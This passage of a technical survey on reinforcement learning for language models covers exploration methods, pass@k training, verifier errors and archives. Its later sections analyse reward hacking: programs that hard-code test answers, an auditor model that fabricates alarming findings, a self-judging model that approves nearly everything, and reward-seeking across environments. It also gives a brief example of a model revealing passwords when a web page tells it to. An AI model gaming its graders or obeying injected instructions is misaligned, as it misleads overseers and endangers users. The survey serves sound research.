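where $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. The bonus is large when few other outputs point in the same direction. If 15 rollouts have the same vector of length 1 and the sixteenth has one at right angles to it, the bonuses are about 0.07 for each of the 15 and about 1 for the odd one out. Two proofs can therefore get different bonuses even though they prove the same theorem.

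On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. It also matched or exceeded the base model's results when given many attempts, which GRPO did not. Its answers were less probable under the base model than GRPO's were. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign of new behaviour, but unusual wording would also make answers less probable, so the better results with many attempts are stronger evidence.

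The method relies on the model's representations to separate real alternatives from nonsense. In an experiment without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to choose which of many finished answers to send to the verifier. Strong models almost always needed fewer checks to find a correct answer than with random choice, but the weakest models did no better or did worse. The bonus also made results worse when answers were sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text looks novel too.

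Standard GRPO increases this risk in failed groups. Because it divides by the standard deviation, the unusual rollout in the example would get an advantage of 3.9 if all 16 were wrong, however small the bonus coefficient. A lone correct answer would get the same advantage. Song and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after the division.

### Written feedback

A rejection doesn't show where a solution went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a second model to write comments that the generator can use to revise its work. The second model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare a failed solution with a correct one, so they first collect the feedback it gives when shown both, then train it to give similar feedback without seeing the correct solution.

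Next, they train the generator with this feedback. It writes a solution, receives comments and revises. The comments affect what the generator tries next, but the reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct.

The generator was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving under RLVR. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of about 150 test problems. The original model had failed all 32 attempts at every problem in the harder set.

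| Training after RLVR had converged | Harder set, first attempt | Easier set, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| Training with written feedback | 14.7% | 47.7% |

The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain, so the model had reached the limit of that training method, not of what it could learn from these problems. With up to 20 rounds of feedback at test time, it reached 27.3% on the harder set, compared with 16.1% for the model given longer RLVR.

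The trained verifier seems to matter more for revisions than for first attempts. On both sets together, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator commented on its own work. Continuing from the first half of a correct solution, as in the hint methods, gave 29.1%. After 20 rounds of feedback, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with the generator's own comments.

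Wu and Raghunathan began with a generator that could already solve some problems in both sets, so their results don't show that comments can start learning when the generator can't solve any. Comments will produce a first success only if one of the revisions is correct.

In programming, the feedback can come from running code. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and revise. On a set of recent competition problems, the model's first draft was correct 34.8% of the time, compared with 32.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 25 rounds of testing and revision raised its accuracy to 38.7%. The model also outperformed its base model at up to 128 attempts. However, each of its attempts could include ten drafts and their test results, so that comparison measures the whole procedure, not just the policy.

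### Training directly on pass@k

The simplest way to make an update favour problems with rare successes is to maximise pass@k instead of the pass rate. The gradient of pass@k, which also appears in the series behind MaxRL, is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$. For $k = 8$, the weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is therefore $8(1-p)^7$:

| Pass rate | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
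| Weight | 0.0000008 | 0.06 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The weight is above 1 only for pass rates below about 26%. Training on pass@8 gives almost no weight to problems that the model solves half the time.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived an unbiased estimate of this gradient from $n$ rollouts, where $n$ is at least $k$. If $c$ of them pass, each accepted rollout gets a weight of $k/n$, and each rejected one gets

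$$\frac{k}{n}\left[1 - \binom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that a random choice of $k-1$ other rollouts includes a success. With 16 rollouts, $k = 8$ and one success, the accepted rollout gets a weight of 0.5 and the rejected ones get about 0.23. With eight successes, all 16 get almost exactly 0.5, so the update treats accepted and rejected rollouts nearly the same. With no successes, every weight is zero.

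A large $k$ can also make the update noisy. If $k$ equals the number of rollouts, one success gives every rollout in the group, including the failures, the same weight. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because groups with no success get no weight. Walder and Karkhanis reduce the noise by subtracting baselines.

When Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on mathematics, using $k = 8$ instead of $k = 1$ lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7% but raised accuracy with 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%. To avoid this trade-off, they suggest starting with a large $k$ and lowering it during training, which they found can improve both accuracies. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that training on pass@k first produces more varied outputs and then better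 single attempts.

The evidence for pass@k objectives on very hard problems is mixed. Walder and Karkhanis report that their method restarted learning on difficult tasks where ordinary training had stalled. Qu and colleagues found that larger values of $k$ consistently worsened results on problems with near-zero pass rates, even when they measured how many problems the model solved within eight attempts. Both results are possible because pass@k objectives can't produce a first success but can amplify occasional ones, which may still occur when training has stalled.

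### Protecting unlikely tokens and outputs

An update can also try to keep rare options from disappearing. The penalty with which Huang and colleagues protect words such as "wait" applies to a sampled token only if three conditions hold:

- The token's probability is among the lowest 0.5% or 1% in the batch, depending on the model.
- Its probability is more than 2% of that of the most likely token at the same position.
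- It has a negative advantage, so the ordinary update would make it less likely.

If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, the cutoff is 1.8%, so the method can protect "wait" at 3% but treats a token at 1% as noise. When the penalty applies, it pulls the policy toward a version of itself without the noise tokens. With this protection, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps, while many methods that control overall entropy collapsed.

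Because of the cutoff, the method can't save a proof that depends on a one-in-a-million token. It also does nothing when a whole group fails, because no token then has a negative advantage. It can still indirectly help a rare proof if each step is fairly plausible.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) starts from a different feature of GRPO, which is that the advantages in a group add up to zero. With one logit per output, an unsampled output's logit changes in proportion to

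$$-\pi(y)\sum_i A_i,$$

so GRPO leaves it where it is. The remedy is to shrink the advantages of correct answers early in training. The sum becomes negative, and the logits of unsampled outputs rise. The paper's method also moves the emphasis from easy problems to hard ones as the model improves. On the 2025 AIME, it raised DAPO's average score over different numbers of attempts from 52.2% to 53.3%.

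This raises a rare output's logit only slightly, because the increase is proportional to $\pi(y)$. If the advantages add up to −4, the logit of a one-in-a-million proof rises by only four millionths of the step size. The logits of unsampled wrong outputs also rise in proportion to their probabilities. The gain probably comes from slower concentration on common solutions. Shrinking the correct answers' advantages too much made training unstable, so the method phases out the reduction.

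### Archives of past successes

A policy can find a good solution once and never repeat it, but an archive stores the solution itself. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It shows a language model some of the better ones, asks for an improved version, runs the result and stores it if it works. The model's weights never change. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496.

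AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same idea to larger programs and stronger models. One result was a way to multiply two $4 \times 4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

Suppose a solution requires four successive improvements, and the model makes each one about once in 1,000 attempts when given the previous best version. Making all four in a single output would take about a trillion attempts. With an archive of earlier versions, it takes about 4,000 attempts, because the model has to find each improvement only once. A policy gradient would have to make each improvement common enough to build on, and later updates could undo that progress.

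An archive helps only if the evaluator scores each improvement higher. A faster program or a larger set of points gets a better score, but a proof checker rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects a useless one. With a pass/fail verifier, the archive stays empty until the first full success. Using an archive also doesn't change the policy, so without the archive, the model still makes each improvement only once in 1,000 attempts.

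Developers can train the policy on stored solutions, but old solutions may fit a changed model badly. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore stores experience as an earlier trained model. Developers first train one model with DAPO, then start again from the same base model. In one of every 16 rollouts, the earlier model replaces tokens to which it assigns a much lower probability than the new model does. The new model learns from this rollout only if the answer is correct, and the replacements stop after 60 steps. This sped up early progress on the 2024 AIME. But the earlier model had to find its solutions by ordinary RLVR, so it may not help on problems that neither model can solve.

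### Before and after the first success

Methods that can help before the first success all use information besides a pass/fail verdict on the model's own samples. Verifiers in the table are pass/fail unless the entry mentions partial scores.

| Change | Valid outputs are rare but sampled | No valid output sampled yet |
|---|---|---|
| Partial solutions as hints | Yes, by making successes more frequent | Yes, if the hint leads to a success and the skill carries over |
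| Worked examples | Often, but results vary by task | Possibly, if the examples teach the missing step |
| Outside demonstrations | Yes, if the style suits the model | Yes, but imitation can damage other abilities |
| Tree search | Yes, if it can judge unfinished work | Possibly, under the same condition |
| Latent Exploration Decoding | Slightly | Only if the solution uses fairly likely tokens |
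| Bonus for new answers | Yes, with modest gains | Possibly, if few answers are plausible |
| Bonus for new representations | Yes, mainly over many attempts | Possibly, but it may reward nonsense |
| Written feedback | Yes | Only if a revision succeeds |
| Pass@k objective | Yes, mainly over many attempts | No |
| Protection of unlikely tokens | Indirectly, by slowing their loss | No, if the whole group fails |
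| Smaller advantages for correct answers | Slightly | No, if the whole group fails |
| Archive | Yes, by keeping each success | Only with partial scores |

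## When the verifier accepts wrong outputs

The update raises the probability of outputs the verifier accepts, whether or not they are correct. A model that explores widely will therefore also find incorrect outputs that pass the verifier.

Suppose a programming problem lists five test cases, and the verifier runs only those. The model writes a valid program with probability 0.001. With probability 0.01, it writes a shortcut that hard-codes the five expected answers. About 10 of every 11 accepted samples are then shortcuts. With 16 rollouts per group, about one group in 7 contains a shortcut, and one in 63 contains a valid program.

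Training makes this imbalance worse. Suppose the valid programs are a single output with its own logit, and there are many rejected outputs, each rare. Under the exact gradient, the shortcut's logit at first rises ten times as fast as the valid output's. The valid output gains a little probability, but starts to lose it once the shortcut reaches about 3%. When the pass rate reaches 99%, the valid output's probability is about 0.00001, a hundredth of what it was before training. The natural gradient would keep the shortcut ten times as likely as the valid output, which could therefore reach 9% at most.

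This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Better exploration doesn't prevent it. For example, a bonus for unusual outputs encourages new shortcuts as much as new solutions.

### Random errors

A verifier can accept a wrong output (a false accept) or reject a valid one (a false reject). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied whether such errors only slow training down or can also reverse it. Let $\varepsilon_a$ be the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts and $\varepsilon_r$ the share of valid outputs that it rejects. The answer depends on

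$$J = 1 - \varepsilon_r - \varepsilon_a,$$

which is the acceptance rate for valid outputs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

A short calculation shows why. If the model's outputs are valid with probability $v$, the pass rate is

$$p = (1-\varepsilon_r)\,v + \varepsilon_a(1-v) = \varepsilon_a + J\,v.$$

If the error rates stay constant, the gradient of $p$ is $J$ times the gradient of $v$, so training makes valid outputs more common if $J$ is positive and less common if it is negative. When $J = 0$, the average update is zero. A judge that accepts 60% of confident wrong answers but only 40% of careful right ones has $J = 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so training against it would make the model worse.

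Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and adding random errors to the verifier's verdicts. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

They conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps with $J = 0.5$, but their equations imply a much longer delay when valid outputs are rare. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in large groups its weight on $\nabla_\theta v$ is $J/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With both error rates at 25%, which gives $J = 0.5$, and half the outputs valid, the weight is 1, compared with 2 for a verifier without errors. This matches their estimate. If only one output in a thousand is valid, the weight is about 1.2 instead of 32,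 so learning is 27 times slower. Only 0.3% of the accepted samples are then valid, so the update is also very noisy.

### Systematic errors

The equation for $p$ assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts all valid programs and a random 1% of wrong ones. If valid programs have a probability of 0.001, about 10 of every 11 accepted samples are wrong, as in the shortcut example. But the verifier accepts different wrong programs each time. Any particular wrong program passes 1% of the time and a valid one always passes, so on average training favours the valid one.

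The verifier in the shortcut example initially makes about as many mistakes as the random verifier, but always on the same output. Both start with a $J$ of about 0.99. $J$ stays there under the random verifier, but under the other, the false-accept rate rises from 1% to 99% as the shortcut spreads, and $J$ falls to 0.01. Although $J$ never becomes negative, valid programs become a hundred times rarer. Measuring a verifier's error rates before training is therefore not enough to determine whether training against it is safe, because training changes which outputs it has to check.

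Averaging several judgments reduces only random errors. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits each instruction into a checklist of requirements and has a language model judge them one by one. If the errors on $K$ requirements are independent, the variance of the average judgment is at most $1/(4K)$, or 0.025 for ten requirements. But a longer checklist won't correct a judge that systematically approves incomplete answers.

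### Gains from random rewards

If a verifier gives random verdicts, $J$ is zero, and a plain policy-gradient step is zero in expectation. Yet Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from spurious rewards.

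Shao and colleagues traced the gains to clipping, and the gains disappeared when they turned it off. Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it, but the upper clipping limit stops some of the increases for unlikely tokens. The increases and decreases then no longer cancel, and probability moves toward tokens that were already likely, as in Park and colleagues' runs with random rewards.

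This is consistent with the result about the expected update, which covers a single step on fresh samples, where the new and old probabilities are equal and clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only on later steps with the same batch. Rad and colleagues calculate that it has no first-order effect on learning when steps are small. The main signal from an informative verifier normally outweighs such a small bias, but random rewards provide no such signal, so the bias can build up over many batches.

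The bias helps if the model's most likely answers tend to be right. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the sampling temperature gave the same Qwen model nearly as large a gain on this test. Shao and colleagues found that the model solved more problems by writing Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. It wrote code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness. So the training seems to have strengthened a habit that was already common and useful in this model.

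A developer can check how much of a gain comes from the verifier by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and comparing the two.

### Checks that can only refute

Many checks that take little compute are reliable only when they reject an output. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often accepted outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were wrong. On three programming benchmarks, between 21% and 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On logic puzzles, 73% of the answers that satisfied the format and other basic constraints were wrong.

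The NOPO method penalises rejected outputs and gives accepted ones no direct reward. The penalty on an output shrinks as the output's probability falls below its probability under a reference model. The penalty is also proportional to the share of rollouts in the group that passed. If four of 16 rollouts pass, each rejected one gets a quarter of the full penalty, and if none pass, the group has no effect.

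The table compares the percentage of problems solved by NOPO and by other methods trained on the public tests. The third row uses both accepted and rejected outputs but gives accepted ones less weight, as Zhu and colleagues did.

| Training | CodeContests, one attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
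| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Accepted outputs at reduced weight | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

GRPO was by far the most accurate with a single attempt, so training against incomplete tests can still improve real accuracy. NOPO did far better with 512 attempts. But NOPO is meant for users without a complete verifier, who would have trouble picking the correct program out of 512.

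NOPO also protects against shortcuts less than it seems to. Because probabilities add up to one, lowering the probability of rejected outputs raises that of accepted ones, including shortcuts. If the reference is the starting model, the average first update with $G$ rollouts is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)p\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

which is gradient ascent on the square of the pass rate. NOPO therefore starts in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient on any single prompt. Its advantage must come from what happens later, when the fading penalty takes effect, and from not singling out the particular accepted outputs that a batch happens to contain.

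The method needs a check that catches enough mistakes. On olympiad problems, a model checking its own answers flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. With 16 attempts, GRPO beat NOPO only on this benchmark, and for only one of the two models, by 77.0% to 76.5%.

### Reward hacking in practice

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained an auditor model to question a target model and report any worrying behaviour. One reward measured how concerning the findings were, and another was a pass/fail reward for investigating targets whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to hack these rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it hadn't established.

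Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and this method proved harder to exploit. They also made sure that half the targets in each batch had nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

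A model that verifies its own outputs can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. Dash and colleagues at Cohere used one model both to write answers and to judge whether they followed the instructions. Updates to the model also changed the judge, which began to approve almost everything. After 400 steps, the measured reward had risen, but accuracy on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. To prevent this, the researchers trained the judge on labelled examples and penalised it for approving too much.

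### Updates that pass every check

Reward hacking can happen without the model looking for flaws in the verifier. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves this for a system that accepts an update only if the measured score rises. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks on a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another. The measured score rises to 1, and the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5.

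The program has lost half of its ability, even though every update passed an error-free measurement of the benchmark score. Moser and colleagues constructed this sequence by hand, so it shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is likely. They propose occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

They also prove that no automatic check can always return a verdict, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, one can write a program that runs the check on itself, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected. This is a worst-case result about programs with unlimited running time. It doesn't affect a proof checker, which only confirms that a given proof is valid.

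### How traits spread

A shortcut is one trait that training can make more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework breaks down changes in a trait's frequency into measurable training pressures. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines.

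The natural gradient gives a simple version of the idea. If a trait appears in a share $\tau$ of rollouts, and those rollouts have an average advantage of $\bar A$, then

$$\frac{d\log\tau}{dt} = \bar A.$$

A trait becomes more common if the outputs that contain it receive more reward than average, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. Suppose half of all rollouts pass, but 60% of those with a certain phrase pass. With GRPO's normalisation, rollouts with that phrase have an average advantage of 0.2, so training reinforces the phrase.

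The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this kind, borrowed from population genetics, to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model's behaviour. The equation needs one constant for the speed of learning, which the developers fitted to a single run and then used to predict results across 318 runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative, but adding its advantage under the reward gave better predictions. The equation also predicted how changes to the reward would reduce misbehaviour.

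*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what the grader rewards and does that, which can succeed in many environments, whereas a specialised shortcut may succeed in only one. Suppose a run has 10,000 rollouts, and in each environment a specialised shortcut appears in 1% of rollouts and successful reward-seeking in 0.1%. With a single environment, the run reinforces the shortcut 100 times and reward-seeking ten times. If the run instead splits the rollouts evenly across 100 environments, each with its own shortcut, it reinforces each shortcut about once. It still reinforces reward-seeking ten times, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the rest.

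In this example, reward-seeking gains the advantage at ten environments. If it were ten times rarer, it would do so at 100. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make up for a low initial probability of reward-seeking.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that the grader rewarded one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Neither experiment varied the number of training environments while holding everything else fixed, so neither tests the hypothesis directly.

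### Bad behaviour that never appears

Removing a rare bad behaviour through training is as hard as instilling a rare good one. If a model does something harmful once in ten million outputs, a run with 5.3 million rollouts, the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has a 59% chance of never sampling it. Even a perfect verifier would then have nothing to penalise. If the model later writes 100 million outputs for users, about ten will contain the behaviour.

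A high training score doesn't show that a model never misbehaves. Even if it misbehaves in one of every 10,000 rollouts and gets no reward for those rollouts, its average reward can be 99.99% of the maximum. The ordinary policy gradient also discourages misbehaviour only in proportion to its probability, so the pressure weakens as the misbehaviour becomes rarer.

The rate can also be much higher outside training. Suppose a model reveals passwords whenever a web page tells it to, but no training prompt includes such a page. The behaviour never appears in training, even with more rollouts on the same prompts. Training on other prompts may still weaken or strengthen the behaviour through shared parameters.

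Developers therefore have to search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, as auditors like Rosu and Wang's do. Adding such a prompt to the training set lets the verifier penalise the behaviour directly. A search that finds nothing is less informative. If a million independent trials turn up no bad behaviour, and the auditor would have recognised it, its rate on that mix of prompts is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, but its rate on other kinds of prompts could still be high.
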